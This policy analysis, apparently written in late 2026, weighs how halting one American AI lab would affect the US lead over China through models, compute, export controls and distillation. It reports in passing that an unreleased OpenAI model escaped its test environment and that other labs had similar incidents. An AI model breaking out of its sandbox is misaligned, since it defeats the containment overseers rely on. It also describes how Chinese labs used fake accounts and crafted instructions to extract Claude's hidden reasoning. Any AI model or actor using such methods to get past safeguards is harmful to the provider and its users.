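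If researchers stay at Anthropic during a halt, the lab can start again quickly, but the country loses their work on new capabilities until it does. A long halt by government order would probably make it harder for Anthropic to restart but keep more of that work in the country, because researchers who want to build new models would leave and other American labs would be eager to hire them. Some might go abroad or start their own companies, but the best-paid jobs are in the United States.

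Rivals would get many of the halted lab's methods by hiring its staff, but they wouldn't get its unreleased models. A model's weights, or parameters, are among a lab's most closely guarded possessions, and Anthropic has been making its own harder to steal by keeping the most sensitive ones in restricted computing environments. These barriers also keep out American rivals. They also couldn't easily take over the lab's internal tools, such as the software that runs its experiments, because those tools are built for its own systems. Anthropic has been replacing third-party software with its own, which would make its set-up even harder to transfer.

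Release dates can hide part of a lab's lead over its American rivals, just as they hide part of the lead over China. In October 2026 Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the remark in a sceptical commentary. If Amodei is right, Anthropic was several months ahead in February, but the public table didn't show it. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, it led by less than one point.

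No outsider can check how large that lead was, and a chief executive has an incentive to exaggerate his company's sacrifices. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about the later training delay, since nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date. If Amodei's account is right, though, it suggests that halting a lab with a much better model in-house sets the country back more than the deletion test shows, and that American rivals can make up most of such an advantage in about four months.

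### When rivals don't fill the gap

This assumes that the other labs keep going at full speed, but they might slow down. A company spending billions to keep up with the leader has less reason to hurry once the leader stops. It could spread the cost over a longer period, or complete safety tests that it would otherwise have cut short.

Some people inside the labs say they would welcome a coordinated slowdown. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development deliberately. The letter says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. He answered "I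 think so" (quoted in Shapira, *Special Report*).

Both statements apply only if everyone slows down, and halting one lab would not meet that condition. The remaining labs would still compete with each other, including for the halted lab's customers. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI allowed for this kind of pressure in 2025 by changing its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Halting one lab would not stop another from triggering that clause.

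Amodei believes a good example can outweigh this pressure. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may work for a safety test or a publication policy, which requires little sacrifice. Stopping work on new models requires far more, and he gives no example of a rival copying that. On present evidence, the other labs would mostly carry on, perhaps somewhat more slowly.

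A more serious possibility is that the government or the labs themselves would stop several companies for the same fault. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's slowdown in August followed the escape of an unreleased model from its test environment. Other labs had incidents of their own, and a regulator that halted one company over such an escape would struggle to explain why the others could continue.

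In the summer of 2026, the United States could probably have lost either OpenAI or Anthropic and kept first place, but probably not both. Without both labs, the top American score on 9 June 2026 falls 7.9 points, or more than six months of progress, from 162.5 to the 154.6 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best Chinese model at the time, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was only one point below Gemini. Kimi K3, released five weeks later, would have led every remaining American model by 2.7 points, or more than two months of progress. The margins of error overlap here too.

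By the end of the year, Google and Meta also had models above the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index, so the United States probably depended less heavily on two companies than it had in June.

### The dispute over one lab stopping alone

The best American model is also the best in the world, so a halt that sets the American frontier back three weeks also delays the most advanced AI by three weeks. The country loses as much time as safety work gains. Stopping one lab could hand China the lead only if that lab were far ahead of its American rivals, and then stopping it would also slow AI down considerably. If the halt would be harmless because rivals would step in, it would also gain very little time for safety.

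In the autumn of 2026, people worried about advanced AI argued at length about this problem. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument with an essay called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that a worried company or employee should stop work on dangerous AI at once and warn the public, whatever competitors do.

Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but thinks he may not get one, so he wants to keep open a fallback he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The AI companies that care most about safety first extend their lead as far as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. Under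 this plan, a careful lab that stopped today would use up its lead too early and have no time left for the later pause, when time matters most.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes a similar argument in economic terms. Safety measures such as closer monitoring take money and time, and a company can sustain them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused now, those behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent of it.

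In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. He proposes that one lab stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities. Its researchers would move to alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and to improving existing products. If others didn't follow, the lab would resume training. A single company could also define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on one definition with competitors.

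Irving's version answers much of the worry about China, because the lab can end the halt before the United States loses much ground. A six-week trial sets the United States back by at most about six weeks of one lab's progress, and by less if the runner-up is close behind. But Irving points out a practical difficulty. To keep its promise, the company would have to decide whether others were really following its example. The evidence would probably be ambiguous, and companies don't usually make large decisions on ambiguous evidence. He concludes that a conditional pause isn't always easier to get than a simple one.

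Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks it amounts to saying "we are the good guys", so we should build dangerous AI before the bad guys do. He finds this hard to distinguish from cruder calls for American dominance, and he thinks a good rule should still work when every side follows it. Chinese labs could just as easily use Plan C to justify their own race. His objection weakens the assumption that everyone can agree on which companies are careful, though it doesn't refute Alexander's prediction that careless companies would catch up.

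Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also disagrees with Alexander. His later commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions whether a careful lab has to be in front. Amodei admits that a company can influence its rivals from second place, though less strongly. On that view, a lab that lost a few weeks to a halt would keep most of its influence on the industry.

The deletion test gives neither side of this dispute much support. Alexander and Decker are right that a lead can disappear quickly, since rivals needed only 47 days to pass GPT-5.5 Pro. But short leads are a problem for Plan C, because the leading lab has only as long as its lead lasts to make its most powerful system safe. That lead was three weeks in June 2026 and less than two months in September. Plan C needs either a much larger lead than any American lab has recently had over the others or an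 agreement among the leading labs to stop together.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks even the entire US lead over China is far too little time to get the risk from AI very low. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he says that will take many years of slower development. He wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China insisted on racing, he would have American development resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing. One company can't negotiate with Beijing, so most of this would be up to the government. But a halt at one lab can still be useful as a signal even if it hardly slows AI, which offers one way out of the dilemma.

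A halt could also be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow AI. If one lab's model attacks other companies' computers, withdrawing it removes the danger even if a rival is selling an equally capable model the next day. Aviation regulators ground a faulty type of aircraft for the same reason, although passengers then fly on other types. Amodei has proposed a similar power for AI regulators, who could stop the training or deployment of any model that fails to meet safety requirements, according to BusinessToday.

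Other American labs can safely fill the gap only if the fault is confined to the halted lab's system. A badly secured test environment or a flaw in one model's training can be specific to one lab, and the country then removes a real hazard and loses little by stopping that lab. If the fault comes from methods that every lab uses, the rival that fills the gap will probably have it too. Removing the danger would then mean stopping several labs, and in the summer of 2026 stopping just two could have put China ahead.

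## How much computing advantage survives the loss of one lab

The deletion test compares models that already exist. Chip supply largely determines which country will build the best models next year, and halting a lab doesn't destroy its chips. The United States loses the use of those chips only until someone else starts building models with them.

### Why compute sets the pace

Reinforcement learning has increased the compute AI labs need, because a model must attempt a problem many times to learn from its successes. American firms now use more than half of their compute for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

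Talent can make up for only some of the missing chips. The AI Futures Project argues that good methods leak so readily between companies and countries that neither side keeps an advantage in them for long. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The group modelled research done by AI systems and estimated that a thousand times as many first-rate researchers would make progress only 25 times faster. OpenAI's budget offers some support for this, since the company spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

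The $6 million usually quoted as the cost of DeepSeek's R1, which made the company look like an exception, covered only the final training run of V3, the earlier model that R1 was built on. The AI Futures Project says that later analysis put the real cost nearer $1.6 billion and that DeepSeek bought many chips just before export controls took effect. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason why labs short of compute would find efficient methods faster than labs with plenty of it.

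### Sixteen times the compute, thirteen months

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, found that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the United States about 13 months ahead. The measured lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

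Capability rises with multiples of compute, so each doubling adds the same number of months to the lead. A sixteenfold advantage, worth 13 months, is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the lead in months is 3.25 × log₂ R. 80,000 Hours appears to use the same scale. It compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

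If a share s of American compute is idle, the lead shrinks by 3.25 × log₂(1/(1 − s)) months. The reduction doesn't depend on the original compute ratio, so idling a quarter of American compute shortens the lead by 1.3 months whether the United States started with ten times China's compute or twenty.

Scott Alexander, who started the dispute over lone pauses, had made a similar conversion from compute to time in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He equated ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years, which makes a doubling worth 3.6 to 7.2 months. On IFP's scale, gaining a year takes about 13 times the compute, so its estimate is close to the lower end of his range.

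| Share of American compute idle | Ratio to China | Loss, IFP's conversion | Loss, Alexander's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4 | 0.5 months | 0.5 to 1.1 months |
| 25%, half of it soon reassigned | 14 | 0.6 months | 0.7 to 1.4 months |
| 25% | 12 | 1.3 months | 1.5 to 3.0 months |
| 50% | 8 | 3.25 months | 3.6 to 7.2 months |
| 25%, all of it soon reassigned | 16 | About zero | About zero |

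The upper end of Alexander's range is hard to reconcile with the measured lead. At 7.2 months per doubling, a ratio of 16 would put the United States 29 months ahead on compute alone, so Chinese labs would have to be making up about 22 of those months in other ways. With IFP's figure, they would have to make up far fewer. Alexander also gives his range in passing, without a calculation.

All the losses in the table assume a halt long enough that the missing compute would otherwise have gone into finished models. A two-week halt can't set anyone back by 1.3 months. Even a 1.3-month loss is only about 1.6 points on the ECI, roughly half the margin of error of a single score.

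It is also unclear whether IFP's ratio of 16 compares labs or countries. ChinaTalk describes it as comparing top American labs with Chinese labs, while 80,000 Hours describes it as comparing the United States with China as a whole. The table assumes 80,000 Hours is right. If the ratio instead compares a typical American lab with a typical Chinese one, halting one American lab would leave the others with as many chips as before, and the ratio would stay at about 16.

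Other estimates don't settle whether the ratio of 16 compares countries or individual labs. The AI Futures Project gave the United States about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of five. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, puts the American share at 74%. Alexander's estimate of ten also compares national totals. Between individual labs, the AI Futures Project's 2024 figures imply a ratio of at least five for OpenAI over DeepSeek and about 15 for Google over DeepSeek. A ratio of 16 in 2026 would be a little high but believable for either comparison.

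Even on the lab-to-lab reading, the effect depends on which lab stops. In those estimates, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. Halting OpenAI would change nothing on this measure, because Google would still be the best-supplied American lab. If Google stopped, the best ratio to DeepSeek would fall from 15 to between five and ten, a loss of two to five months by the formula. That is surely an overestimate, since Google uses part of its compute for things other than AI and having the most chips did not give it the best models. The formula works better for countries than for single companies.

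### One lab's share, and who owns the chips

By the same 2024 figures, Google had a fifth of American compute and OpenAI had between 7% and 13%. Idling all of OpenAI's chips would eventually have set the United States back by 10 to 20 days, and idling all of Google's would have set it back by about a month. The AI Futures Project expected the leading American company to have 15 to 20% of world compute by 2026–27, or 20 to 27% of the American total. If that forecast is about right, a quarter of American compute is a fair guess for the largest lab's share today, but too high for the others.

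A training halt wouldn't idle all of these chips, because the lab would still be serving its customers. It could also use its spare chips to serve more customers at lower prices. If some of those customers came from American rivals, the rivals would need fewer chips to serve customers and could use the freed chips for training.

The halted lab may not own its chips. OpenAI has long rented from Microsoft and more recently from Oracle, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta mostly use their own data centres, as does xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A halt at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore leave much of the hardware with cloud companies that could rent it to others. If Anthropic gave up chips it rents from Google, Google could also use them for its own models.

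New users for the halted lab's computing power should be easy to find. According to 80,000 Hours, Amazon has said it won't have enough computing power to meet customer demand this year or next. 80,000 Hours also notes that when export controls keep a chip from going to China, somebody else buys it, usually an American customer.

Contracts are the main obstacle to transferring a halted lab's computing capacity to its rivals. A company that reserves data-centre capacity for several years usually has to pay for it even when it isn't using it, and the owner can't promise the same machines to somebody else. A lab that expects to resume training in six weeks has little reason to give up chips it might not get back. It could sublet them if the lease allows, but a rival is unlikely to plan a large training run around machines it has to return the following month.

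The chips also differ. Google and Amazon design their own, and software written for Nvidia's chips won't run on them without changes. China is the extreme case. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes how Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu and Tencent to help them move their Nvidia code to Huawei's chips. An American lab would find the switch easier, because the software for Google's and Amazon's chips is more mature and some labs already use several kinds of chip.

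There is some evidence from Asia that data centres don't find new users for freed chips at once. When Washington tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies in November 2026, data centres in the region were left with spare capacity despite the worldwide shortage, as Tom's Hardware reports, citing Bloomberg. The parallel isn't close, because those operators had just come under new legal restrictions that would put off some customers, and an Oracle data centre in Texas wouldn't face those restrictions.

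In a halt of a few weeks, the lab would give up hardly any of its training compute, but the halt would end before much computing time was lost. In a halt of a year, others would probably be using most of the chips. The worst case for compute may be a halt of several months that everyone keeps expecting to end soon, because the lab would hold on to its chips the whole time.

### Where China gets its chips

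According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only 16 times as much to use. China closes much of that gap with American chips, which will provide about two-thirds of its AI compute by the end of 2027. Without those chips, the ratio would triple from 16 to 48, close to the ratio in production.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 of the 910 series in 2025, according to Blablová and Rahman. Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, although most were versions it had slowed down to comply with export controls. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, reportedly discards more than half of what it makes, while its Taiwanese competitor TSMC discards about a tenth.

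By 2026, memory had become a second bottleneck. AI chips need very fast memory that China can't make in sufficient quantity, and American rules have banned its sale to China since December 2024. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes, so better factories alone wouldn't solve Huawei's problem.

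The gap in chip quality is also growing. In 2025, Nvidia's best chip was about three times as fast as Huawei's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2,000 trillion operations per second at its lowest precision, compared with 35,000 to 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Many Chinese developers have used Huawei chips to run finished models and saved their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek is now trying to do without foreign chips and is rewriting its software for Huawei's.

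China could buy more American chips legally than it does. In January 2026, Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect the Chinese chip industry. Chinese firms turned to graphics cards for gaming and design, which fall just under the limits in the export rules. They have bought more than a million from Nvidia this year to use for AI, 80,000 Hours reports.

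The known cases of chip smuggling are small. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, equivalent to about 3,600 Nvidia H100s at their original price of about $44,000 each. Nobody knows how many shipments went undetected, but Blablová and Rahman think smugglers probably brought tens of thousands of powerful chips into China in 2024. Enforcement can help. When Malaysia, under pressure from Washington, began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

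Renting is the largest channel. ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent has a deal to rent from Oracle, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model.

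Chan testified at a House committee hearing on China in April 2026 that both export controls and a lack of capital hold back Chinese labs, especially start-ups. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If Washington dropped its controls, these companies would buy more chips but couldn't afford to match the American labs.

### The November rule on rented chips

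Renting chips abroad was apparently legal for Chinese companies until late 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as a result. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to those four countries or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It also applies worldwide to data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China.

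"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,824 (989 × 16), and the limit is about 758 of these chips. The engineers with the suitcases had about 2,400 chips, assuming the usual eight per server, and would have been well over the limit.

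Operators can't easily avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because data centres that share workloads count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already in place abroad if the operator starts using them for Chinese customers above the limit. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

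A company now needs a licence to rent a Chinese lab enough chips for a large training run. Before this rule, some of the computing capacity that a halted American lab gave up might have gone to a Chinese customer, since cloud companies can serve both countries' labs. Oracle, for example, has rented to both OpenAI and Tencent. In that case, the halt would have added to China's compute as well as reducing America's.

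Moonshot has the most to lose. It rents the compute it uses to train its models and prefers foreign providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who told Reuters that its next major release could take a year or more, twice the usual interval, if it lost all overseas access. Capacity within China couldn't make up the shortfall, and the source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Since Moonshot has the best Chinese model, the American lead could grow by more than the drop in China's total compute would suggest.

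The effect on Zhipu is less clear. Tom's Hardware blames the delay to GLM-5.5 on reduced access to chips, but the chip rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay, and existing rental deals could continue for the time being. One of Reuters' sources said that American defences against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. The chip rule was a reason to expect further delay. In the meantime Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model a quarter the size of the planned GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. Labs can adapt to a shortage, but Zhipu's own claim is weak evidence of how well.

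### Leaks, and doubts about the law

The new rule may not last. The announcement by BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity did not fall under the export rules, and it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such rentals. It now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. An operator that challenged the rule in court could quote the bureau's earlier advice.

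Chinese companies are also looking for ways round it. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has also reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, so it is under real pressure, at least for now. Anthropic calls export controls "incredibly successful" while accusing Chinese labs of exploiting loopholes in them. Anthropic competes with those labs and has an interest in stricter controls, but the reported delays at Moonshot support both claims.

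The administration could also change its policy again before a long halt ended. It approved the H200 sales in January, then tightened the rental rules that November after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a Chinese businesswoman.

### If China pooled its chips

A better objection to this arithmetic is that models are trained by companies rather than countries. The AI Futures Project holds that the advantage depends on how much compute a single project can bring together. In its scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 until one national project has 10% of the world's compute, while American compute stays divided among companies, the largest of which has 15 to 20%. That company then has only 1.5 to 2 times the Chinese project's compute, an advantage worth two to three months on IFP's scale, even though the United States as a whole still has five times China's compute.

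In that scenario, halting one American lab would matter a great deal. If the largest stopped and the next had only 10% of world compute, the advantage over the Chinese project would disappear, at least until somebody reassigned the chips. But if a lab with 10% stopped and all its chips went to an American rival with another 10%, the rival would double its compute, and the United States would have a stronger leading project than before the halt.

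As of late 2026, China showed little sign of pooling its chips. Moonshot was looking for its own suppliers in Europe while DeepSeek was moving to Huawei. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman described an industry divided among dozens of developers that used much of its compute to run finished models for users. Beijing could order companies to pool their chips, but moving chips from Alibaba or ByteDance to a national project would take them away from services that hundreds of millions of people use. Pooling would also take time, so it is a much more plausible response to a year-long halt than to a six-week one.

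### A halt compared with a change in export controls

Changes in export controls can alter the ratio of US to Chinese compute far more than halting one lab can. Alexander uses an earlier IFP projection of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed sales of advanced chips to China.

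| Change | Ratio | Effect on the US lead |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of American compute is idle | 16 → 12 | −1.3 months |
| Half of American compute is idle | 16 → 8 | −3.25 months |
| China loses a quarter of its compute | 16 → 21 | +1.3 months |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 31 → 10 | −5.3 months |
| The US also allows sales of advanced chips | 10 → 2 | −7.5 months |

The last two rows use a single year's additions, so the full effect would appear only if the same pattern continued until new chips outnumbered old ones. Beijing may also refuse chips it could buy, as the H200 episode shows. Even if the effect were half as large, unrestricted chip sales would reduce the US computing advantage nearly three times as much as leaving a quarter of US compute idle.

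Alexander uses these figures to argue that safety rules would have too little effect to matter, since he expects testing and disclosure to add 1 or 2% to the cost of training. That would cut a tenfold computing advantage to 9.8-fold and set the United States back about three days. His conclusion doesn't extend to a halt at the largest lab, which could cause a setback about 14 times as long if the chips stayed idle.

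By the same arithmetic, only the ratio of American to Chinese compute matters, so Washington could make up for a quarter of American compute standing idle by cutting Chinese compute by a quarter. American chips will make up two-thirds of China's compute, and renting is the largest of the three ways China gets them, so rented chips should account for more than a fifth of its total. If the November rule cut off all rented chips, it would add at least 1.2 months to the American lead, nearly enough to offset idling a lab with a quarter of American compute, though weaker enforcement would offset less.

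## What Chinese labs lose when an American lab stops

Chinese labs depend on American models as well as American chips. They train on the models' answers, use the models to write and grade training tasks, and adopt methods that American labs have shown to work. When an American lab stops, Chinese labs lose some of this help, so they slow down too. How much they slow down depends on how useful the help was and how easily they can get it from another American company.

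### Why copying costs less than practice

Reinforcement learning is expensive because many attempts fail. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 tries, the lab pays for about 200 attempts, each of which may run to thousands of words, to get one success. The feedback on each attempt is often just whether the final answer was right, and a model that never succeeds learns almost nothing from the problem.

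In distillation, a lab sends a question to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's worked solution word by word. Training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over the whole answer, where x is the question, yₜ is word t of the teacher's answer and p is the probability the student gave to that word. One request that returns a 2,000-word solution gives the student about 2,000 corrections. American labs can't use this shortcut at the frontier because, as Hindustan Times points out, they have no stronger model to copy.

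DeepSeek used distillation, which trains one model on another's output, to raise the score of one of its own small models on a popular mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. The small model was trained on 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek's most powerful model. Because DeepSeek owned that model, it could generate as many examples as it liked. Matching a frontier model through distillation takes far more data than this experiment used.

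*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, states that a distilled model's quality depends partly on how many of the original model's outputs the lab can get and how much compute it has for training. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) likewise argues that labs need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. The November rule on rented chips could therefore also reduce what Chinese labs gain from American models.

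### Other ways to draft

Besides distilling the leading labs' models, labs that follow them can wait for the price of training materials to fall. Labs buy ready-made environments for reinforcement learning, such as software with bugs to fix and tests that check the fixes. According to ChinaTalk, the leading labs pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets, which often sell more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. A lab that waits can spend the savings on something else.

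Chinese labs also learn from American labs which projects are worth starting. A source told the newsletter AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The newsletter says Chinese equivalents of new American models typically arrive four to six months later. Chinese labs also learn from blog posts, gossip and espionage.

Chinese labs also use American models as research assistants. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to build reinforcement-learning environments and to research the design of its models. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Unlike distillation, this kind of use speeds up a lab's work even if the lab never trains on the model's answers.

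Halting one American lab would leave most of these channels open. Suppliers would still sell last year's environments, and researchers at the other labs would still publish and talk informally. Chinese labs could still copy anything the halted lab had already proved. Only the research assistance depends on access to a running model, and Chinese labs could use other American companies' models for that.

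### What drafting is worth in months

The most detailed estimate comes from IFP. According to ChinaTalk, it found that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of the 13 months by which the American compute advantage should set them back. IFP had little evidence to calibrate this estimate, and used results such as DeepSeek's experiments distilling its own R1 model. Applying those results to a whole country's progress is a large extrapolation, because Chinese labs had to get their data from American companies that were trying to stop them.

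The remaining 6.5 months fit the measured lag of about seven. But the ChinaTalk article adds two months to that lag because American labs keep models in-house for longer. With a compute advantage worth 13 months, a nine-month lag would leave only four months for everything China gains from drafting. The article also suggests that drafting as a whole is probably worth more than 6.5 months. Both adjustments can be right only if the compute advantage is worth more than 15 months.

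Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap could almost double. The newspaper puts the gap at three to six months, so by his estimate distillation shortens it by slightly less than that. Both his estimate and IFP's imply that distillation cuts the gap roughly in half, and they differ mainly on its size. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before adding restrictions. Estimates so far range from three to six and a half months, but the evidence is thin.

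### What Anthropic says it caught

In February 2026, Anthropic made its first detailed accusation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them.

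| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |

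The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, four-fifths of them from Alibaba. Hindustan Times gives the total as more than 180 million messages in five months. The counts cover different periods, so the totals make some labs look less active than they were. DeepSeek had about half as many exchanges per day as Alibaba, but less than a tenth as many in total. Some of the rise since February may also come from better detection.

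The labs particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls this the most expensive capability to build. Instead of its raw reasoning, Claude sends customers a coded reference that Anthropic's servers use to find the reasoning later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into full text in new sessions. Alibaba simply included in every request an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer.

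All these counts are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check them against its logs. The company competes with the labs it accuses, and it wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal. But OpenAI and Google have also reported campaigns against their models, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. The National Security Agency named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data taken illicitly from American labs, as Chris McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Some of these official statements may rely on what the companies told the government. The Jamestown Foundation's evidence is more independent because it comes from Chinese research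 papers, some of which describe how to distil without being detected.

The accused labs have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to requests for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters in October. According to AI Under Heaven, the Communist Party's theoretical journal Qiushi defended distillation in August as a legitimate technical practice that keeps AI open to the world, and dismissed the charge of intellectual property theft. This defends the practice but does not deny that Chinese labs engage in it.

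Even if every count is accurate, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a lab gained from them. Alibaba collected more than six times as many as Moonshot between May and July, yet Moonshot has the best Chinese model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges the impact of the February campaigns to be "very mixed". It says that most distillation is fairly benign and uses a model to clean and refine data the lab already has, which many different models can do. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the labs' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't quantify them precisely.

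### What each kind of halt takes away

An access halt has the quickest effect. Chinese labs immediately lose both a model whose answers they use for training and its help with research, and some of their own customers might notice. Anthropic reports that in one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. DeepSeek did something similar with some users of coding tools. Without Claude, both would have to answer those requests with their own models, though they could still train on the transcripts they had saved.

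How much Chinese labs lose also depends on which models the halt covers. The June ban applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the Chinese campaigns concentrated on Anthropic's older Opus models. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. A ban on a lab's newest models can therefore hurt ordinary customers while Chinese labs continue to distill the older ones.

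A release delay deprives Chinese labs only of material they don't yet have. For example, Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected customers, and says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. ChinaTalk argues that if American labs held every new model back for another six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. The true gap between American and Chinese labs could then stay the same or even widen. But if only one lab delays its releases, Chinese labs can still learn from the other labs' models.

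During a training halt, Chinese labs could keep using the halted lab's existing models to train their own for as long as the existing models were better. With a seven-month lead, the halted lab's best model would stay ahead for about seven months if Chinese labs kept their usual pace. A six-week halt would therefore have little effect on them. After a year, the best Chinese labs would have little left to learn from the halted lab's models, although weaker labs could still benefit.

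### Turning to the next American model

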